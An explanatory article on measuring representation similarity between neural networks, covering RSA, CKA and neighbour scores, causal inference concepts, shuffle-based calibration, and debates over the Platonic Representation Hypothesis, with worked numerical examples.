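# Causal inference on learned representations: testing what similarities between models explain

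## What is representation similarity, and what would explain it causally?

Representation similarity is how similarly two systems arrange the same inputs in their internal activity. The systems may be two neural networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a human brain. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron, and that list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Even networks built by different people for different purposes often have similar representations, and this similarity tends to correlate with other factors, such as accuracy or shared training data. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, offers ways to find out why.

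*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of 19 image-classification tasks also represented images more alike. It also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the captioned pictures. Huh and colleagues infer that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. However, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the language–vision trend weakens on collections much larger than the original 1,024 image–caption pairs. Even an undisputed correlation would fit several causal explanations, and knowing exactly what the similarity scores measure helps to distinguish them.

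### From vectors to a score

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representation as a matrix of one layer's activations, with a row for each of N inputs and a column for each of D neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe representations geometrically, with each neuron as an axis and each input as a point, and focus on how the points lie relative to one another.

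Subtracting one network's vectors from another's does not work because the two layers may have different numbers of neurons. Even when the numbers match, neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights attached to them, changes the vectors but not the network's outputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity score should also ignore rotations of the whole space, because no orientation is special under the usual random starting weights. But they prove that a score that ignores all invertible linear transformations, including stretching and shearing, gives every full-rank representation the same value once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples.

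Neuroscientists met this problem when they tried to match the units of a model to the channels of a brain scanner. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a way around it. Researchers show both systems the same n inputs, compute how similar (or dissimilar) each pair of inputs is within each system, and record the results in an n-by-n similarity matrix for each system. The two matrices have the same size and row labels regardless of the number of neurons or scanner channels, so researchers can compare them directly.

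Three ways of doing this recur in the literature. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the n(n−1)/2 entries on one side of each table's diagonal, writes them out as a list v, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr( v(D_A), v(D_B) )

Here D_A and D_B are the tables of distances in systems A and B. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns as a popular distance measure, and Euclidean distance as an alternative. Researchers often compare D_A and D_B with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances.

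Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of networks, starts from inner products instead of distances. Subtract from each neuron its average over the inputs, then let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the vectors for inputs i and j in system A, and Lᵢⱼ the same in system B:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 when the tables agree up to a common scale factor. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, the main measure of Huh and colleagues (with k = 10), keeps much less of the table. For each input i, find the set N(i) of its k nearest other inputs in each system, and average the share that the two sets have in common:

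mutual k-NN = (1/nk) Σᵢ | N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i) |

A toy case with three inputs shows how these behave. Network A has two neurons in the chosen layer and network B has three.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| dog | (1, −1) | (1, 2, 0) |
| truck | (−3, 0) | (−2, −2, −1) |

Each neuron's activations already average zero. In A, the squared distances are 5 between cat and dog, 26 between cat and truck, and 17 between dog and truck. In B, they are 5, 17 and 26, respectively. Both networks place the cat and dog close together and the truck farther away, but the truck is closer to the dog in A and to the cat in B.

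For RSA with Spearman's correlation, the distances rank 1, 3, 2 in A and 1, 2, 3 in B, which gives 0.5. (Pearson's correlation of the unsquared distances gives 0.78.) For the neighbour score with k = 1, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbour in both networks but the truck's nearest neighbour differs, so the score is 2/3. With k = 2 the score would be 1 for any vectors, because each input has only two others. For CKA, the inner products in A are 5, 2 and 9 on the diagonal and 1 (cat–dog), −6 (cat–truck) and −3 (dog–truck) off it; in B they are 2, 5 and 9, then 1, −3 and −6. The products of matching entries in the full tables sum to 175 and the squared entries of each table sum to 202, so CKA is 175/202, or about 0.87. Nearly half of the 175 comes from the truck's inner product with itself.

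The same two networks score 0.5, 0.67 or 0.87 because the scores measure different features of the arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that a nonlinear change to all distances that keeps their order leaves every neighbour set intact but can lower CKA. Huh and colleagues chose to compare neighbours after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, reasoning that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Unrelated systems can also score above zero by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates scores against randomly paired inputs, as Shi and colleagues recount. A claim that two models are similar therefore needs to specify the score, the layer and the set of inputs.

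Representation similarity concerns internal activity. Functional similarity is the agreement between two models' outputs, and it has its own measures. Output three means "dog" in both classifiers, so their output coordinates do line up, and a score that ignored the order of those coordinates would treat confident predictions of different classes as equivalent.

### Three questions behind one correlation

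A similarity score may correlate with something outside the representations, such as data overlap, accuracy, or brain activity. People who report such a correlation may have quite different goals.

Researchers may want to know what makes two systems similar. To test this, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained their own models. They set the proportion α of training examples that two models shared, trained ten pairs per image dataset from different random seeds, and measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Similarity rose with α in nearly all the models and datasets they tried, and it also rose with the overlap between the models' tasks.

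Or they may want to know which shared property the score reflects. Language models show brain alignment, which means that a linear map from a model's representations predicts, to some extent, the recorded brain activity of people taking in the same text. The map might work because of whatever makes the model good at predicting the next word, because of information about single words, or because of something else that both model and brain pick up. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) reports that next-word prediction and word-level information do not fully explain the alignment. Even when we know that shared training data made two models alike, we may not know whether the similarity concerns grammar, topic or sentence length.

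Finally, researchers may want to know what similarity itself causes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares two versions of the language model BERT, one that kept its brain alignment and one made to align badly. On one dataset, recorded with Harry Potter text, alignment was significantly lower in the second version for six participants, but the two versions did not differ significantly in language modelling. If they differ in some other ability, the lost alignment is at least a candidate cause, which it could not be if the second version had become worse at everything.

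The trend that Huh and colleagues found can seem to answer any of these questions. Their own explanation is about what causes similarity. They argue that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. They also report that language models closer to a vision model do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. That could be a benefit of alignment or a by-product of scale, and the scatter plot would look the same either way.

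### The vocabulary of causes

Suppose a researcher downloads several hundred pairs of public language models and finds that pairs with more training data in common have more similar representations, as measured by CKA. A *causal graph* represents a possible explanation, with one node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y wherever X directly affects Y. Here the arrows might run from data overlap to similarity, from similarity to shared errors, and from whether the two models have the same developer to both overlap and similarity. Judea Pearl, who built much of this framework, stresses in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that the assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which asserts that one variable has no direct effect on another.

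The developer is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. A company that reuses its data probably also reuses its architecture, so overlap and similarity would correlate even if overlap had no effect on similarity. The inputs can also be a confounder. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, took ResNets, a standard type of image network, and scrambled two of them by adding random noise to every weight. In the first layer, these two had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a properly trained network and a fine-tuned copy, because pictures with similar pixels stay close together after almost any first layer. When Cui and colleagues removed the part of each similarity matrix that could be predicted from the similarity of the raw pictures, the scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained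 pair.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause has its effect. If shared data makes representations alike, and alike representations lead to shared errors, similarity is a mediator between data and errors. Holding similarity constant would remove the part of the effect that passes through it, so a researcher who wants the whole effect of shared data on errors should not do so. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it can create a misleading correlation between them. Suppose a leaderboard lists only accurate models, and a model can be accurate because of a huge training set or an unusually good design. Listed models with little data will tend to have good designs, so data and design quality will correlate negatively on the leaderboard even if they are unrelated among models in general.

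An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of recording the value it happens to take. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Li and colleagues intervened on overlap when they chose α. The researcher who downloaded models did not intervene, so that comparison also reflects every other difference between the developers. The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study aims to measure, such as "the average change in final-layer CKA, over pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on the image set CIFAR-10, when α goes from 0 to 0.5". "The effect of data on similarity" is too vague to be an estimand.

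*Identification* means showing that the available data and assumptions fix the value of the estimand. In the running example, let X be overlap, Y similarity and Z the developer variable. If Z is the only common cause, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

To apply the formula, the researcher measures the relation between overlap and similarity separately among same-developer pairs and different-developer pairs, then averages the results according to how common each kind of pair is. Every term on the right-hand side of the formula comes from observation, so the researcher gets an interventional quantity without training a model, provided that each kind of pair includes cases at the overlap in question. If nobody recorded Z, the effect is not identifiable under this graph, and collecting more pairs would not change that. Pearl also points out that this three-variable graph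 has no testable implications. The data therefore cannot show that the assumption about Z is wrong, and the answer depends on what the researcher knows about how people build models.

### What each kind of evidence permits

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns P(y | x), the probability of y when we observe x. For example, how similar are pairs of models that share much data? *Intervention* concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when we set X to x. How similar would pairs be if we made them share much data? *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome is already known. If two models share half their data and have a CKA of 0.9, what would their CKA have been had they shared none? Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y under X = x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.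 An answer at a higher level can settle questions at a lower one, but, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also notes, a higher-level question does not in general reduce to a lower-level one. Adjusting for a confounder can answer an interventional question from observations, but it relies on the graph for causal information that the observations lack.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a rule for research on the internals of language models. A claim should name its estimand, the interventions that define it, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish, and it should not go beyond the level of its evidence. Their example is refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request.

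At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records which ones the model refuses, and finds that the representation h at some layer predicts refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. The confounder problem can also arise within a single network, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and refusal.

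At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the representation with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might also produce refusals, and the effect has not been shown to hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

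For a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, the counterfactual question is what change in activity would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of how the variables produce one another.

Joshi and colleagues hold that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results told in counterfactual language. I would call this the most debatable part of their position,

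 because a network differs from a patient in one respect. Pearl separates the top two levels on the ground that nobody can treat a patient and then observe the same patient untreated. Anyone with access to a network can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and one activation changed, and for a question about raw activations that comes very close to a counterfactual answered outright. The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, because no one has a trusted structural model that ties the activations to the concept. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open problem when such overwriting coincides with a true counterfactual.

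To estimate how often claims go beyond the evidence, they also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. That figure depends on how the annotators assigned verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, and many researchers may use such verbs out of habit, without intending a causal claim. The figure is informative as a measure of ambiguous writing, but it would be unfair to treat it as an error rate.

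Some pragmatists in the field object that a method that succeeds on well-chosen test tasks doesn't need this causal framework. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere, and whether it does is itself a question of identification.

The same rule applies to comparisons between models, where an abstract's wording can overstate or understate the evidence. Computing CKA between two downloaded models and relating it to their accuracy shows only an association, even if the abstract uses a causal verb. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that data and task overlap "positively correlate" with similarity, which understates their evidence. Because they set the overlap themselves, it is interventional for the small image and text models they trained. Extending the result to the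 large commercial models whose overlapping web data prompted the study is an extrapolation.

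## How much of a similarity score comes from the measurement?

The similarity score between two models can rise without the models having more in common. A wider layer, a deeper network or a different set of test images can be enough to raise it. Larger models tend to be wider, deeper and more accurate, so a score that rises with size will also rise with accuracy, and the models will appear to converge. Size is then a confounder, because it is linked to accuracy and also affects the score through the way similarity is measured.

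### Width: unrelated representations can score 0.43

Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, start from two representations that have nothing to do with each other. Give each of n inputs a random vector of d numbers, and call the resulting table X. Then give the same inputs a second, independent set of random vectors, Y. Every number has mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA, rewritten in terms of neurons instead of inputs, is

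CKA = ‖C‖² / ( ‖S_X‖ × ‖S_Y‖ )

Here C holds the sample covariances between the neurons of X and those of Y, S_X and S_Y hold the covariances within each set, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries.

One might expect C to vanish, because the neurons are unrelated. Each entry does average zero, but in a finite sample it misses zero by a little, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up squares, so the misses accumulate instead of cancelling. C has d² entries, which gives

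E‖C‖² = d² / (n − 1)

For the denominator, suppose the numbers are Gaussian. S_X has d diagonal entries close to 1 and d(d − 1) others with an expected square of 1/(n − 1), and the total comes to E‖S_X‖² = d(n + d)/(n − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and a width of 768, this is 768/1,792, or 0.43. At a width of 4,096 it is 0.80. For the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, each of an input's k neighbours in one system has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, so with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs the expected score is about 0.01 at any width.

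Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues show that the average CKA over all ways of pairing the n inputs is exactly √(PR_A × PR_B)/(n − 1). PR, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of a centred similarity matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. It is roughly the number of directions along which the activity varies substantially. A layer with 4,096 neurons whose activity varies mainly along 50 directions therefore has a much lower chance level than 0.80.

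Width also inflates the score of models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations that mix a common signal with private noise. If the signal makes up half the variance, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. But if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. In a very wide space, random vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so each similarity matrix has large, nearly equal numbers on its diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere. CKA compares these matrices, which match almost perfectly whatever the inputs were.

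An unbiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, and adjusts the remaining sums. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of columns, while the unbiased version correctly showed no similarity. RSA hardly has this problem. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its chance level stayed near zero at every width.

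### Depth: the best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows beforehand which layer of a language model ought to match which layer of a vision model. Researchers commonly score every pair of layers and report the highest result. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 offer M = 288 pairs, and the highest of 288 noisy scores will exceed their average even if the models are unrelated. If chance scores scatter around a mean μ with a spread of σ, then

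E[highest score] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C, and this holds even when neighbouring layers resemble each other. In a simulation with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores at 128 layers than at 2.

The size of this effect depends on σ, which depends mainly on the number of inputs. For debiased CKA with randomly paired inputs, Shi and colleagues derive an expected squared score of 2/(n(n − 3)), where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.0014. If the scatter is roughly normal, the best of 1,000 independent layer pairs would then beat the average by only about 0.005, far less than a width effect of 0.43. With 50 inputs, the excess would be about 0.09. On large input sets, the bigger problem with the search is probably that a deeper model has more layers, one of which may happen to have an unusually high chance level.

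### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly, with a procedure that works for any score. They keep both sets of vectors but shuffle which input in one model is paired with which input in the other. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the models' inputs without changing either model's width or internal geometry.

The example with the cat, dog and truck is small enough to shuffle in every possible way. The correct pairing gave a CKA of 0.87. The other five pairings give 1.00, 0.76, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.27, and the average of all six is 0.63, as the formula with participation ratios predicts. The perfect score comes from matching network A's cat with network B's dog and A's dog with B's cat. A third of all pairings score at least 0.87, so the correct pairing's score is not unusually high here.

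With more inputs there are too many pairings to try, so the procedure samples them:

1. Compute the score s_obs for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times (200 to 500 in their experiments) to get s₁ to s_K.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s_obs, and compute the p-value:

   p = (1 + #{k : s_k ≥ s_obs}) / (K + 1)

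4. Sort all K + 1 scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 500, this is the 476th of 501.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

   s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is just another random pairing, so its score is equally likely to land at any rank among the K + 1 scores. This makes p a valid probability without any assumption about how the activations are distributed. The added 1 counts the correct pairing, so p cannot fall below 1/(K + 1). In the three-input example, p = (1 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.33. All of this holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in clusters, such as several frames from each video, the shuffling has to preserve the clusters.

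To correct for the search over layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, and takes the maximum. The researcher then compares the observed maximum with the maxima from repeated shuffles. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best one leaves some of the inflation caused by the search.

On unrelated random data, the procedure found a relationship in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. For CKA, it closely matched the debiased formula. Gröger and colleagues also tried it on two families of vision models, using the same 1,024 images each time. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

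### What became of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues then retested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim by Huh and colleagues that more capable models converge on one representation of the world. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, 204 model pairs in all, on the original 1,024 image–caption pairs. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times it. For evenly spread features, chance CKA would range from 0.16 to 0.89 across those widths.

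For each score, they correlated the similarity of a model pair with the language model's rank in capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(Procrustes similarity rotates one set of points onto the other and measures how far apart they remain. Because it is costly to compute, its row covers only one family of vision models.)

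Calibration barely changed the trend in the neighbour score, but the trends in scores that use the whole geometry shrank or vanished. Calibration therefore removed most of the evidence that better language models are *more* similar to vision models in their overall geometry, although all 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and the neighbour score. A correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, though, and the drop for unbiased CKA is hard to attribute to width, because that score has a chance level of zero at any width.

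Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close those inputs are. When they used a version of CKA that depends only on exact distances between very near points, most model pairs scored no higher than chance. The Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one, since two identical geometries have identical neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not hold.

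Three later disputes concern how much the retest proves. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend, because the threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has 0.55 and 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.25, which reverses the order. This would happen even if the large model's best match occurred at a layer pair whose own chance level was only 0.20. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict a drop of this kind from each model's features alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the features as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated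 trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because the retest shows that the original CKA trend was poor evidence, not that there is no trend.

The second dispute is about the word "local". You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the neighbour score is local and does not depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. To separate these two differences, they introduced a global score that does not depend on exact distances. For each model, they build a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and tree overlap rose with model size much as the neighbour score did. The two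 scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs.

They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / t )

D_A and D_B are the link's lengths in the two models, each rescaled by that model's typical large distance. The tolerance for differences between them is set by t, with smaller values being stricter. A 10% disagreement gives a weight of 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.39 at t = 0.1. At t = 0.1, the local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. At t = 0.01, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. Some fall is inevitable under a stricter rule, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Their better evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened for both scores. On this account, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

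The global half of that conclusion is weakly supported, however. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models' trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score with k = 1. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap had no established trend with model size.

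The third dispute is whether an input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are close enough to it to count as local. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million and k, the number of neighbours, stayed at 10. The score was stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. In a small collection, two models may both match a car to the only other car, but among millions of items the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the input. But pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large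 collections, so fine agreement is possible at that scale, though image and text models show little of it with each other. Newer language models also don't continue the original trend when capability is measured by reasoning tests.

### Easy features dominate the score

Even a similarity score well above chance gives some shared features far more weight than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, as measured on a held-out test, and both had the same role in the output. Yet according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the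 easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only around 5%.

Linear CKA magnifies the gap in variance between easy and hard features. A feature's contribution to the numerator is proportional to its variance in one network times its variance in the other, so if the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one in both networks, it contributes a hundred times as much. A network that had never learned the hard feature would therefore score only slightly lower.

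RSA has a similar problem. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features and found that two networks computing the same hard features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only easy ones. A researcher who used these scores to judge which networks compute the same features would be wrong.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in many ways, reaching the same answer through different intermediate steps that leave different patterns of activity. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Changing the order or balance of the training data could therefore change a similarity score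 even if the networks still compute the same things. The bias toward easy features isn't universal. ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour in some tests, although colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured hard features.

### The choice of inputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a ranking of model pairs by similarity on one set of images carries over to another. The researchers computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the resulting lists between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Models that are relatively similar on one dataset therefore tend to be relatively similar on another, but there are many exceptions,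 and similarities on datasets of medical scans or aircraft correlated poorly with those on most other datasets.

The training objective made the largest difference. Rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable when one model had learned from labelled images and the other from images paired with text. The objective is partly confounded with the training data in this sample, because only the image–text models trained on the largest datasets.

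The choice of images also affected the relation between similarity and accuracy. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers a thousand varied categories, the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic claim holds for only some datasets. A reported relation between similarity and accuracy therefore depends on both the models and the test images, and a shuffling test on a single dataset cannot separate their effects.

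### What a small p-value leaves open

Shuffling tests only the hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated. Most of the 204 pairs of vision and language models reached p ≈ 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. They would have reached the same value whether both models had learned some crude feature of the scenes, the same associations from overlapping web data, or something deep about how the world is organised. A larger calibrated score would not distinguish these cases either, because a single easy feature can account for much of a score.

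In the scrambled image networks of Cui and colleagues, the first layers matched largely because both networks saw the same pictures. Shuffling the pictures in one network would break that match, so the test would correctly report a relationship. To learn that the pixels were responsible, a researcher has to regress out the similarity of the inputs, which requires an assumption about causes that shuffling cannot provide.

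## Do models with similar representations behave alike?

Two networks can share a representation and still give different outputs, so a similarity score well above chance does not establish that they behave alike. Networks with different representations can also give identical outputs. Some theorems connect representations with behaviour, but they either use a different definition of similarity from RSA and CKA or cover only a network's last layer.

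### One function, many similarity matrices

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. Weights W₁ turn an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and weights W₂ turn h into the output W₂h, with no nonlinear step anywhere. Now take any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ with GW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output becomes

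W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

which equals the old output for every possible input. The hidden vector, however, has changed from h to Gh. If H holds the hidden vectors of all the inputs, the table of their inner products has changed from HᵀH to HᵀGᵀGH. Rotations and reflections leave this table alone, but most other choices of G alter it.

Suppose the network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), and let G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row. G leaves the cat at (1, 0) and moves the dog to (1, 1). The cosine between the two vectors was 0. Their inner product is now 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The new output weights first undo G, which returns the dog to (0, 1), so the two networks give the same output for every input. Judging by the hidden layers, a researcher would still say that cats and dogs are unrelated in one network and fairly similar in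 the other.

Two networks can also have identical hidden layers and behave differently. If we swap the two rows of W₂ but keep the hidden layer, the network labels every cat a dog, yet any similarity score between the old and new hidden layers is perfect.

Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of a linear network's weights that minimizes error on a given task, and found that the hidden vectors could take almost any arrangement. In one solution, the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. Nobody has such a complete description for nonlinear networks, but their hidden representations can also change without changing the outputs. For example, adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero changes the similarity matrix but not the outputs. Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden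 activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

Ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary representations like the elephant, so something must narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues tested whether robustness to noise could do this. If the noise is in the input, the expected extra error depends on ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product of the two weight matrices. G cancels out of that product, so robustness to input noise does not determine the representation, and neither does low error on new data.

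Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds the inputs. In the example, let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and let both weight matrices start as the identity. The sum is 2 + 2 = 4. After inserting G it is 3 + 3 = 6, although ‖W₂W₁‖² is 2 in both cases. Four is the lowest sum that any network computing this function can reach, and only rotations and reflections of the original hidden layer reach it. These all have the same similarity matrix. The result holds in general for two-layer linear networks: the solutions most robust to weight noise all share one similarity matrix, which the training data determine.

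Comparing two networks with RSA is therefore informative about their function when both have been under some pressure of this kind, such as a penalty on large weights. In the nonlinear digit networks, versions with rescaled, added or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster under weight noise, as the linear theory would suggest. It is not yet known how strongly training puts large models under such pressure.

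### A proof that seems to contradict this

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This appears to contradict Braun and colleagues' result because the two papers use both terms differently.

| | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Representations are similar if | their similarity matrices match | each contains all the information about the input that the other does |
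| Functions are similar if | the networks' actual outputs match | the best possible readouts of the two layers would do equally well on a task |

Formally, let X be the input and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two representations. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

where I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X for someone who already knows Z₁. The proof is short. If neither representation adds anything about the input, neither can add anything about a label computed from the input, so the best readouts must do equally well.

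By this definition, the two cat-and-dog networks have the same representation, because multiplying by G or G⁻¹ turns one hidden layer into the other. The network with the swapped output rows also counts as functionally similar to the original, because a better readout of its hidden layer would name the animals correctly. The two results can both be true because the guarantee concerns what can be read out of a layer, and a model's behaviour also depends on what its later layers do with that layer's output.

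Almudévar and Ortega make the definition practical with *usable information*, the information that a limited family of predictors can extract. The representations h and Gh are equivalent if the family contains all linear maps, but not if it contains only rotations. To score similarity, they compute the share of variance in one representation that the best allowed map predicts from the other, in both directions, and use the lower value. In fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91) tracked the version of this score that allows rotation and uniform scaling.

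They tested the theory on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. To measure functional similarity, they trained a simple map from one model's layer into the rest of another model, then compared the combined model's accuracy with the original's. As the representational score approached 1, the probability that the combined model kept over 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low scores kept their accuracy too, since a task requires only part of the information in a layer. On a dataset with 100 fine and 20 coarse categories, functional similarity was almost always higher for the coarse categories. The tests included no transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and compared convolutional networks only with each other.

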